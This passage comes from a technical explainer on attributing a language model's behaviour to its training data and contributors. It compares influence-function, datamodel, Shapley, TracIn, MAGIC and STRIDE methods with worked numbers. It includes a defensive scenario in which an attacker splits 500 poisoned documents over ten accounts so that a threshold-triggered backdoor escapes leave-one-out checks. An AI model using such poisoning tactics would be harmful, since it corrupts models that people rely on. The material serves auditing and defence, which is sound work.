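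### EK-FAC: compressing the curvature

For a 13-billion-parameter model, the full curvature matrix would have about $1.7\times10^{20}$ entries, far too many to store. Earlier researchers avoided building it by solving for the product $H^{-1}v$ iteratively. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps. They needed this product only once per query, because they could apply the inverse to the behavior gradient and then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient. Even so, the largest model anyone had analyzed had 300 million parameters until Grosse and colleagues reached 52 billion in 2023 with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

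The approximation relies on the structure of a network layer. Take a layer that turns $M$ input numbers into $P$ outputs through a table of $MP$ weights. For one token, the gradient for this table is the product of two short vectors, the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its outputs. EK-FAC treats the layers as unrelated and, within each layer, treats $a$ as independent of $s$. The layer's curvature then splits into two small matrices:

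$$G_\ell\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$. Inverting the large matrix only requires inverting the two small ones. "Eigenvalue-corrected" means that the method keeps the principal directions of $A$ and $S$ but remeasures how much gradients vary along each combination of them.

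A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its exact curvature matrix would have 4.5 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 352 million numbers for it, roughly five times the number of weights. It discards all interaction between layers and most of the interaction within each one. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that more data cannot remove the resulting error, because it comes from the assumed structure.

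Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and scored only the multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), this shortcut lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 on a tiny language model and cut the time to score a pair of examples by about a quarter.

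Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once per model. After that, most of the compute goes to the gradients of the training examples. EK-FAC doesn't store these, so the auditor has to recompute them for each batch of queries. Grosse and colleagues estimate that searching the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. They tried two ways to reduce this. One was to run a keyword search and score only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it excludes any text that influences the model without resembling the query. The other was to compress the query gradients until hundreds of them fit in memory, so that many queries could share one pass over the training data. The compression caused little error, but they still had only enough compute to search a fraction of the corpus.

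EK-FAC also lets an auditor see which parts of a long document the influence comes from, because the score is a sum over layers and over the tokens of the training text. Grosse and colleagues warn against reading too much into a single token's score, since the gradient at each position depends on the text around it.

### LoGra and LoRIF: storing gradients in a smaller form

An auditor who expects many queries would rather compute each training gradient once and store it. Full gradients are too large for that, because each has as many entries as the model has parameters. Random projection shortens them by multiplying them by a random matrix. Dot products between the projected gradients approximate those between the originals, and longer projections give more accurate approximations.

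For a large model, the size of the random matrix is itself a problem. An ordinary projection would need a matrix with about 69 billion entries to shorten the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs to 4,096 numbers. LoGra, the method in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), shortens the layer's inputs and its output gradients separately, to 64 numbers each, and multiplies the results to get a 64-by-64 table. Its two random matrices have about half a million entries in total, and it never has to compute the full gradient.

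LoGra stores this table for every training example and every layer, plus a curvature matrix for the shortened gradients. It discards the part of the gradient that the random projection misses, along with the interaction between layers. Storage grows with the number of examples and the size of the table. So does query time, because each query reads every stored gradient. *LoRIF* reports that loading gradients took 96 percent of LoGra's query time on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model.

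*LoRIF* (for low-rank influence functions) compresses LoGra's output in two ways. It replaces each 64-by-64 table with the product of two vectors of 64 numbers, or with a sum of a few such products, so the simplest version keeps 128 numbers instead of 4,096. It also keeps only the strongest $r$ directions of the curvature. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the curvature along kept direction $j$, the inverse multiplies a gradient by $1/(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)$ along that direction and by $1/\lambda$ along all the others. The method therefore preserves influence in the low-curvature directions but treats them all as equally constrained by the training examples.

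The following results are for GPT-2 small, with about 233,000 training examples and 487 queries. The LDS column gives each method's accuracy.

| Method | Kept for each example | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Nothing | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| Dot product, no curvature | Projected gradient | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| LoGra, large projection | Projected gradient | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
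| LoGra, medium projection | Projected gradient | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, high quality | Sum of 32 products | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoRIF, low storage | One product | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |

At the same projection size, adding the curvature raised the score from 0.058 to 0.312 and required almost no extra resources. Shrinking the projection lowered the score less than leaving out the curvature did, but cutting LoGra's storage to a quarter still reduced its score by about a third. LoRIF's main advantage is that it can use a larger projection and then compress the result. EK-FAC remained the most accurate, so for a single important fault in a small model, the auditor may prefer to wait the 20 hours it takes.

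*LoRIF* extends the comparison to Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, with 3.8 million training examples. Repeated retraining is infeasible at that size, so the paper uses a "tail patch" test, which takes one more training step on a highly ranked example and measures how much the probability of the queried answer rises. The average rise was 0.39 percent for examples chosen by LoRIF and 0.18 percent for those chosen by LoGra, and LoRIF used about a quarter less storage. On OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF nearly matched LoGra while using 81 GiB of storage instead of 1,639 GiB.

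All of these large-scale examples were fine-tuning data. The method still requires computing a gradient for every training example before storing it, and for a pretraining corpus that first pass takes more compute than any other step.

### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then searched the whole corpus for the passages that most influenced the model's answers to 5,415 factual prompts. They stored 65,536 numbers for each passage, 87 terabytes in total. Storing more numbers per passage was still improving the search's accuracy for this model when they ran out of memory.

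Their method, TrackStar, adds several corrections to a projected gradient:

1. It divides each parameter's gradient by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the training program had already estimated. An auditor can do this only if the developer saved the program's internal state along with the model.
2. After projection, it applies a curvature correction that partly reflects the queries themselves. This reduces the weight of anything the queries have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
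3. It scales every vector to length 1, so the final score depends on the direction of the gradient and not on its size.

Chang and colleagues tested the corrections on a smaller collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where they knew which ones stated each fact. The middle column of the table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first and near 0 if such sentences come far down the list. The last column gives the tail-patch result for the top ten sentences.

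| Ranking method | Finds sentences that state the fact | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| With length 1 | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| With length 1 and ordinary curvature | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| The sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52% |

Scaling the gradients to length 1 helped most. Without it, long, irrelevant passages ranked highest because their gradients were large. TRAK, an earlier projection method by Park and colleagues, scored 0.401 when choosing from 300 candidates per query but 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million, so good results on a short list are weak evidence of how well a method will do in a full search.

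More surprisingly, the last two rows show that keyword search was far better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state a fact, but one step of training on TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as training on keyword search's choices. Even training on sentences known to state the fact had less effect than training on TrackStar's choices. The same pattern appeared in the full corpus, where the rise was 2.11 percent for TrackStar and 0.83 percent for keyword search.

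Many of the influential passages supported an answer indirectly. For example, when the model answered "Addis Ababa" to a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. It probably strengthened an association between the name and the country. Other passages made a common answer more likely in general, and a few had no visible connection to the answer, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for a prompt about the city where Cadillac began. The overlap between influential passages and those stating the fact grew with model size and the amount of training.

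The tail patch probably exaggerates the difference. A single training step moves the parameters roughly along the example's gradient, so the test favors methods that compare gradients. It also measures only what the finished model can still learn. If the model learned a fact early from a sentence that states it, the gradient on that sentence may now be small. Another step on it then changes little, even though the model might not know the fact without that sentence. Chang and colleagues suggest this saturation as one reason passages stating very common facts rank low. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one gradient step and full re-optimization gave almost unrelated rankings, which is another reason not to treat a tail patch as a substitute for retraining.

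For the kettle fault, the auditor should therefore use both a keyword search, which finds pages that name the kettle, and TrackStar, which can find pages that don't. But scaling gradients to length 1 discards their size, which an audit of contributors needs. Two passages with the same gradient direction get the same score even if one gradient is fifty times larger, so the scores no longer estimate the size of an effect, and their sum for each contributor has no clear meaning.

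### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. Instead of calculating how one set of parameters would shift, they consider a whole cloud of parameter settings around the finished model, with more probability on settings that fit the training data well and lie close to the finished parameters:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i;\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\Big)$$

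The constant $\gamma$ controls how tightly the cloud surrounds the finished model. The influence of an example is the change in the average of $B$ over this cloud as the example's weight changes, and a standard result from statistical physics turns that change into a covariance:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_m)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z_m;\theta),\,B(\theta)\big)$$

If $B$ tends to be high at parameter settings where the loss on an example is low, giving that example more weight favors those settings and raises $B$. For the ten numbers, this approach gives the same result as the earlier calculation. With $\gamma=0$, the cloud for $\theta$ is a bell curve centered at 2 with variance $1/10$. The covariance between the outlier's loss and $\theta$ is $-9\times\tfrac1{10}=-0.9$, so the score is 0.9 and the predicted change on removal is again $-0.9$. (The formula uses the sum of the losses instead of the average,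 so there is no division by $n$.) Kreer and colleagues prove that for models with an invertible Hessian, the leading term of the Bayesian score is the classical influence function. The remaining terms capture higher-order curvature in the loss that the classical formula ignores.

The software draws settings from the cloud by continuing to train the model while adding random noise at each step and pulling the parameters back toward their finished values. At each draw, it stores only the loss on every training example and every query, not gradients or curvature. The method works for any layer type, including the attention layers that EK-FAC usually leaves out, and it can score every pair of tokens at once. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the most strongly linked tokens were words and their translations, and numerals and their spelled-out forms. Kreer and colleagues report that the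 method predicts the results of retraining as well as the best classical approximations do.

The paper acknowledges that drawing fairly from such a cloud is notoriously difficult for neural networks and that the usual guarantees for noisy training may not hold, so the scores can have a systematic error that more draws will not remove. There is also no rigorous way to choose $\gamma$ or the temperature, another setting that controls the spread of the cloud. These settings are part of the score's definition, so two auditors who choose them differently are estimating different quantities. In the experiments, the LDS stayed stable across a wide range of settings, so the choice is less worrying for rankings than for the sizes of the scores.

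The Bayesian method suits an audit with only a few queries because it skips the fitting step that EK-FAC performs once and reuses across queries. But its compute grows with the amount of data the auditor wants to score, since each draw requires the loss on every candidate example. Computing a loss takes roughly a third of the work of a training step, so a hundred draws over a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as 33 training passes over it. For the retailer's assistant, that restricts the method to the fine-tuning data or to a shortlist of pages from another search.

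## Estimating influence from training runs

Gradient methods predict the results of retraining. If an auditor can do some retraining, leaving out a random half of the contributors in every run is better than removing one contributor at a time. Each run then provides information about all of the contributors, and a regression can separate their effects.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed this idea for single examples. They fix a query, draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, train a model on each and record the behavior measure $f(S_j)$. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the result from a list of which examples were present:

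$$g(S)=w_0+\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[i\in S]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[i\in S]$ is 1 if example $i$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The fit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$, which sets a coefficient to zero unless a nonzero value reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The fitted formula is called the datamodel. Fitting it doesn't use the contents of the examples, and the same trained models can be reused for any number of queries.

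If the subsets are random halves and there are enough runs, the coefficient $w_i$ from an unpenalized fit is the average output of the models trained on example $i$ minus the average output of those trained without it, apart from a scaling factor close to 1. It therefore describes the example's effect when about half of the other examples are missing.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the 50,000 pictures, at 17 seconds per network, and used the hard margin to measure behavior. On new random halves, the formula's predictions correlated above 0.99 with the actual outcomes, averaged over 100 networks per half. The researchers then removed between 10 and 1,280 specially chosen pictures from the full set. They had not fitted the formula to this kind of change, but the correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96.

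Those removals also show that influence can be concentrated in a small part of the training set. For about half of the test pictures, removing a particular 0.4 percent of the training set was enough to make the networks misclassify the picture. For a fifth of the test pictures, removing fewer than 40 training pictures was enough. The best alternative method for choosing which pictures to remove required more than 600 removals to do the same.

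Researchers don't know why a linear formula works so well for neural networks, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that they have very little justification for it beyond the results.

### One coefficient for each contributor

An auditor can include or exclude all of a contributor's data together instead of single examples. The formula then has one coefficient for each contributor, however many documents each supplied.

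The number of runs depends on the number of coefficients and on the noise. If each of $p$ coefficients belongs to a contributor that is present in a random half of $m$ runs, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{m-p}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of whatever the formula leaves unexplained, including seed noise. In the invented review-site example, the noise between seeds was 0.16 and the auditor wanted a standard error of 0.04. That requires $m-p=64$. For 100 suspects, with everyone else's data always present and one more coefficient for the baseline, the auditor needs about 165 runs. Leave-one-contributor-out retraining would take 32 runs with all the data and another 32 for each suspect, or 3,232 in total. The saving comes from using every run for every suspect, and it shrinks if the effects don't add up neatly, because the misfit then raises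 $\sigma$.

Ordinary regression would need more than 40,000 runs to cover all 40,000 names on the ledger. The auditor can use fewer by assuming that only a few contributors matter. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) applies a theorem from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a mostly-zero list of numbers from a few sums. If only $k$ of $n$ effects differ from zero, the number of measurements needed grows as $k\ln(n/k)$. For 10 influential contributors among 40,000, that is 83 times an unspecified constant. The theorem assumes that effects add exactly and measurements contain no noise, so 83 is an optimistic guide to the scale. The CIFAR-10 experiments show that assuming few contributors matter can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, since a fit with the penalty on 10,000 networks predicted better than a fit without it on 300,000.

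An auditor could also sort the 40,000 contributors into 200 bundles of 200, regress on the bundles, and then regress on the members of the worst bundle. At the noise level above, each stage takes about 265 runs. This works if one contributor is responsible, but it can miss a party whose accounts landed in different bundles. Several hundred runs may be feasible for fine-tuning a small assistant but are impractical for pretraining a large one.

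### Three contributors whose data overlap

A small example shows what these coefficients measure and where they differ from leave-one-contributor-out retraining. Suppose the auditor trains eight models, one for each possible combination of contributors A, B and C, and keeps everyone else's data in all of them. The output is a score for the faulty reply, set to 0 for the model trained without any of the three. Assume there is no seed noise.

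| Present | Output | Prediction of the regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 |
| A | 4 | 3.25 |
| B | 4 | 3.25 |
| C | 1 | 1.75 |
| A, B | 5 | 5.75 |
| A, C | 5 | 4.25 |
| B, C | 5 | 4.25 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 6.75 |

Removing any one contributor from the full set lowers the output from 6 to 5, so by leave-one-contributor-out retraining, A, B and C are equally responsible, with a score of 1 each.

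The regression gives a different result. The four models with A have an average output of 5 and the four without it average 2.5, so A's coefficient is 2.5. B's is also 2.5, and C's is 1. Because A and B supplied overlapping data, adding the first of them raises the output by 4, and adding the second raises it by only 1. Each therefore looks dispensable while the other remains, although removing both lowers the output by 5. C adds 1 in every combination.

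The coefficients still don't give the effect of every removal. They predict a drop of 2.5 if the auditor removes A, but the actual drop, which is A's realized influence, is 1. They correctly predict a drop of 5 for removing A and B together, whereas adding up the leave-one-out results would have predicted 2. The gap between 2.5 and 1 indicates that A's effect depends on who else is present.

The same calculation helps with the attacker who spread 500 poisoned documents over ten accounts. Suppose that the backdoor appears exactly when at least 250 of the documents are present, which means five accounts or more. Every account then has a leave-one-out effect of zero. In random halves, a given account makes the difference whenever exactly four of the other nine are present, and that happens in 126 of 512 combinations. Each account's coefficient is then about a quarter of the backdoor's full effect.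 The auditor would find all ten accounts without having linked them first. (The ten coefficients add up to about two and a half times the full effect, so their sum is not an estimate of what the attacker did.)

The coefficients depend on how much data each run leaves out. If each contributor is present in 90 percent of runs instead of half, exactly four of the other nine accounts are present less than 0.1 percent of the time, and the coefficients nearly vanish. Ilyas and colleagues describe the same effect with images. When the subsets are nearly as large as the full training set, they always contain enough images similar to an ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky to support the model's prediction, so no single training image receives much weight. Smaller subsets reveal the effect of larger groups, but a behavior that depends on a handful of unusual documents is easier to isolate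 with larger subsets, because in small ones it is usually absent for several reasons at once. An auditor who doesn't know whether a behavior depends on a large group or a few documents could use both small and large subsets, as Ilyas and colleagues did with subsets of 10, 20, 50 and 75 percent.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the $n$ contributors and the payoff $v(S)$ is the output of a model trained on the data of the contributors in $S$. Let the contributors join one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when contributor $k$ joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

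$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all contributors, and $|S|$ is the number of contributors in $S$. Three contributors, A, B and C, can join in six orders. A adds 4 in the three orders where it joins before B and 1 in the three where it joins after B, so A's value is the average, 2.5. B's value is also 2.5 and C's is 1, so the values add up to 6, the full output.

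The agreement with the regression is a coincidence of this small example. A regression on random halves gives every combination of the other contributors the same weight, so with many contributors it mostly reflects combinations of about half of them. The Shapley value gives each size of combination the same total weight, from none of the other contributors to all of them.

Ghorbani and Zou applied this calculation to training data in 2019 and called it Data Shapley. The players are training examples, and the payoff is the trained model's performance on test data. An exact calculation requires training a model on every combination of players, which means more than a million models for 20 players. In practice, researchers sample random orders of the players, but each order still requires many trainings.

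The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions, which people often describe as fairness:

- The values add up to the full output minus the output with no contributor.
- Two contributors who make the same difference to every combination receive the same value.
- A contributor who never makes any difference receives zero.
- If the payoff is a sum of two measures, the values are the sums of the values for each.

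These conditions assume a given list of players, and the result depends on that list. Suppose A registers two accounts, A1 and A2, and puts its whole collection in both. Either account has the same effect as A had, and the second adds nothing, so the model is the same as before. B now adds 4 if it joins before both accounts, which happens in a third of the orders, and 1 otherwise. Its value therefore falls from 2.5 to 2. Each of A's accounts receives 1.5, so A's total rises from 2.5 to 3.

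Using two accounts can also lower A's total. If A's collection works only as a whole and A puts half of it in each account, neither account has any effect until the other joins. B then adds 4 in two thirds of the orders, so its value rises to 3 and A's total falls to 2. The regression gives each of the duplicated accounts 1.25, which leaves A's total at 2.5, but B's coefficient still drops to 1.75. Under either method, the auditor has to decide who counts as one contributor before interpreting the results.

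Under the second condition, a newspaper and a web archive that copied all its articles receive the same value, because none of the conditions depends on who wrote the text. The conditions also make a contributor's share depend partly on a model trained on that contributor's data alone, which is odd for language models because nobody would release one trained on a single forum.

The Shapley value therefore suits a developer who wants to divide a payment and has agreed on who the parties are. An auditor who must tell the retailer what will happen if it drops A needs the leave-one-out result. If the auditor suspects that A and B overlap, they also need the effect of removing both together.

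### TRAK: a linear stand-in for retraining

Park and colleagues, whose LDS the auditor has already met, designed TRAK to approximate a datamodel without the thousands of trainings. TRAK treats the network as if its output were linear in the parameters near their final values. Training a classifier then becomes logistic regression, with each example's gradient as its list of features. Statisticians have a good approximation for the effect of dropping one example from a logistic regression, and TRAK applies it:

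$$\tau_i=\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The vectors $\phi_i$ and $\phi(q)$ are the randomly projected gradients of the model's output on example $i$ and on the query. The rows of $\Phi$ are the vectors $\phi_i$ for all training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$. If the model confidently predicts the correct answer, $1-p_i$ is near zero and the example receives a low score.

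The formula closely resembles an influence function with projected gradients. TRAK differs mainly by averaging the result over several separately trained models or checkpoints, which reduces the effect of any one seed. With $k$ models or checkpoints, $N$ training examples and $n$ queries, the auditor must compute $k(N+n)$ gradients. After that, another query takes little extra work. The method's weakness is that its linear approximation describes the network around the final parameters and ignores how training reached them.

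### TracIn: adding up the steps of one run

A training run leaves its own record of what each example did. One gradient step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the query by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step lowers the loss on the query. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds up these products over the run. Since nobody saves the parameters after every step, it uses a few saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_C$ with their learning rates:

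$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\eta_c\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_c)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_c)$$

A positive score means the example lowered the loss on the query. The method needs no curvature matrix and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It can also credit an example the model learned from early in training, when the example's gradient was still large, if the developer saved a checkpoint from then. The formula describes plain gradient descent, so it fits less well when the optimizer rescales each parameter's gradient, as it does in most language-model training.

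Wang and colleagues use the same idea in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024). They treat each gradient step as a separate game in which the examples in the batch are the players and the payoff is the change in the loss on the query. To a first approximation, the examples' effects in one step add up, so each example's Shapley value is its own gradient product. A second-order version also counts interactions within the batch and splits them between the examples involved. By the fourth fairness condition, an example's values from all steps add up to its value for the run. The calculation happens during training, so it requires no extra models.

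The one-run version measures a different quantity from the original Data Shapley. The original averages over the orders in which contributors might have joined, whereas the one-run version uses the order in which the data arrived. If A's pages happened to come first and the model had learned the association by the time B's arrived, B's gradients would be small and A would get most of the credit. This split would be a fair description of that run but a poor basis for paying A and B.

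Adding up steps also misses how later training changes the effect of earlier examples. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, starting at 0, with the loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.5. It trains on the value 4, which moves $\theta$ to 2, and then on the value 10, which moves it to 6. With $\theta$ as the behavior measure and a checkpoint at every step, TracIn's sum assigns 2 to the first value and 4 to the second. But without the first value, $\theta$ would have ended at 5, so the first value's actual effect is 1. The second step moved $\theta$ halfway toward 10, which halved the first value's contribution.

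### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, account for this erasure by differentiating the final output with respect to each example's weight, through every step of training. Let $w_i$ be the weight on example $i$, equal to 1 in the original run and 0 if the example is absent, and let $f(w)$ be the behavior measure of the model that results. MAGIC predicts

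$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i-1)$$

with the derivatives taken at the original weights. This is an influence function in the original sense, but it uses the actual training procedure and not a formula for the lowest point of the loss. It needs neither an inverse Hessian nor damping.

The calculation goes backward through the run:

1. Compute the derivative of the behavior measure with respect to the final parameters.
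2. Return to the last training step. Work out how the weight of each example in that batch affected the outcome through that step, and store the result.
3. Convert the derivative into one with respect to the state before the step.
4. Repeat until the first step, and add up each example's stored results.

In the one-parameter example, step 3 halves the derivative on the way back through the second update, so the first value's contribution changes from 2 to 1, which is correct.

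Storing the parameters from every step of a long run would take too much space. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which stores only a few of them and retrains short stretches to recover the others. For a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY needs about $T+T\log T$ training steps in total, and the number of stored states grows as $\log T$. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The auditor must also be able to reproduce the run exactly, with the same starting parameters and the same batches.

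MAGIC fixes the seed and predicts how this particular model would have behaved with some examples missing and everything else unchanged. This suits the retailer better than a datamodel, which predicts how models trained by this procedure would behave on average. Because the seed is fixed, seed noise doesn't affect the outcome, and a perfect prediction is possible.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three models: ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10; GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text; and Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions through a small set of added weights. They removed random parts of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, called the LDS. For small removals, MAGIC's LDS was near 1.0 in all three settings. EK-FAC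 and TRAK mostly stayed below 0.4. With 1 percent of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on the image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

MAGIC's rankings were accurate, and its predictions were also close in size to the actual losses. The other two methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same chart. The comparison slightly disadvantages TRAK, which averages over several models to estimate the training procedure's typical behavior, because here it had to predict effects specific to a single seed.

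The scores fell as more data were removed, clearly so at 20 percent, because MAGIC still relies on a straight-line estimate. Its derivative describes the effect of a small change while everyone else's data are present, so it can miss the influence of contributors whose data overlap, much as leaving one out does. For the attacker with ten accounts, an exact derivative could be close to zero for all 500 poisoned documents, because removing any few of them would leave the backdoor in place.

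MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not change the derivative sharply. Many standard training procedures fail this requirement. Developers can often find a smooth variant, but the model under audit may not have been trained with one. A simpler remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the calculation from there, but this assigns no influence to the data in those first steps.

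### Many queries from a few backward passes

MAGIC needs a separate backward calculation for each query, so 500 queries would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC do most of their computation once and reuse it for every query, so they need less than MAGIC when there are many queries. But for a single query on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom found both 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC.

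The problem doesn't arise if the auditor cares only about the average loss over 500 questions about the kettle, because that average is itself a behavior measure and one backward pass gives its exact derivative. It arises when the auditor wants a separate list of suspects for each question, for example because the questions may expose several unrelated faults.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a single backward pass can measure any weighted combination of queries. The influences form a table $Y$ with a row for each query and a column for each training example. MAGIC computes one row per pass. A pass on a combination with weights $z$ returns $z^\top Y$, a mixture of all the rows. The method makes $B$ such passes, each followed by a forward calculation through the run that measures how strongly each query relates to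 the mixture. It then estimates each row by the closest combination of the $B$ mixtures.

The choice of mixtures depends on the purpose. MAGE, one of the two algorithms in the paper, minimizes the total squared error of the table. Queries with large influence scores dominate that total, so MAGE may recover them well and the others poorly. The second algorithm, SPELL, weights all queries equally, which suits an average LDS. The following scores are for 500 queries with 1 percent of the training data removed. The language model has 92 million parameters, and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

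| Method | Backward passes | LDS, image classifier | LDS, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random mixtures | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL scored highest of the methods that need less computation, but with a tenth of MAGIC's passes it reached less than 40 percent of MAGIC's score. Attribution evidently varies too much between queries for 50 mixtures to represent 500 rows. On the image classifier, MAGE with 100 passes reduced the relative error of the table to 0.16, but its LDS was only 0.34. An auditor who checked only the error would overestimate the quality of the attributions. For a few important queries, running MAGIC on each is a better use of the same computation.

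When Chen and colleagues removed 5 percent of the training data instead of 1 percent, MAGIC's LDS fell to 0.78 on the image classifier, which they trained from scratch, but stayed at 0.996 on the fine-tuned language model. Fine-tuning changes a model less than training from scratch does, which may keep the linear approximation accurate as more data is removed.

### STRIDE: imitating the subsets

STRIDE returns to the regression on random subsets but avoids training a model for each. Dagli and colleagues leave the finished model unchanged and learn a small correction for each subset. If $h_x$ are the model's internal activations on a text $x$ and $o_x$ its output logits, the corrected logits for subset $k$ are

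$$\tilde o_k(x)=o_x+b(h_x)\,a_k$$

The function $b$, shared by all subsets, condenses the activations to 32 numbers, and each subset $k$ has its own table $a_k$. Training adjusts both so that each correction improves predictions on its own subset and changes little elsewhere. A third objective encourages the corrections' effects to add up across examples. The auditor then applies every correction to a query, records the change in loss, and uses penalized regression to recover a score for each training example.

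Dagli and colleagues pretrained four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters and trained further models on 256 random subsets to check the scores. STRIDE's LDS was between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for LoGra and 0.08 to 0.10 for a simple measure of shared words. For the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one GPU. The team extrapolated from a partial run that LoGra would have taken about 52 hours.

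That score is the best in the comparison, but it is still weak evidence of which contributor was responsible. In fine-tuning tests on a model with 500 million parameters, STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.40, and TracIn scored between 0.09 and 0.15. The highest STRIDE score came from a dataset with only five test subsets, too few to rank reliably.

The claim that the corrections reproduce retraining is also uncertain. Dagli and colleagues fit them without any retrained models, by rewarding better predictions on the subset's own text. That resembles training slightly more on the subset rather than retraining without it, and the two can differ, as Li and colleagues found when they compared one gradient step with full re-optimization. Removing the objective that makes effects add up lowered the LDS by roughly 40 percent or more at every model size, so the regression depends on that objective.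 But A and B's effects in the three-contributor example do not add up, and a method that pushes its corrections toward additivity is unlikely to detect such an overlap.

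## Adding example scores into a total for each contributor

Most of the methods described so far give a score to each training example, but the retailer's ledger lists contributors. The usual practice is to add up the scores of everything a contributor supplied. If the scores are influence functions, the estimate of contributor $k$'s realized influence is

$$\hat\Delta_k=\frac1n\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_k}\mathcal I(z_i)$$

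Adding example scores takes almost no computation. If two accounts turn out to belong to the same person, the auditor can combine their totals without computing new gradients. Adding also introduces no error, because the influence function multiplies every example's gradient by the same inverse curvature, so a group's influence equals the sum of its members' influences. But the total may be a poor estimate of the effect of removing a contributor, because an influence function describes a very small change in the weight of training examples, and removing a contributor may be a large change.

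### Removing three values out of ten

Suppose the model is again a mean, now of seven values of 1 and three values of 11, and one contributor supplied all three 11s. The mean is 4. Each 11 has a gradient of $4-11=-7$, so the predicted change in the mean from removing it is $-0.7$, and the contributor's total is $-2.1$. Removing all three actually lowers the mean to 1, a change of $-3$.

The same shortfall appears whenever someone removes $m$ of $n$ values from a mean. If the removed values have mean $\bar z_S$, then

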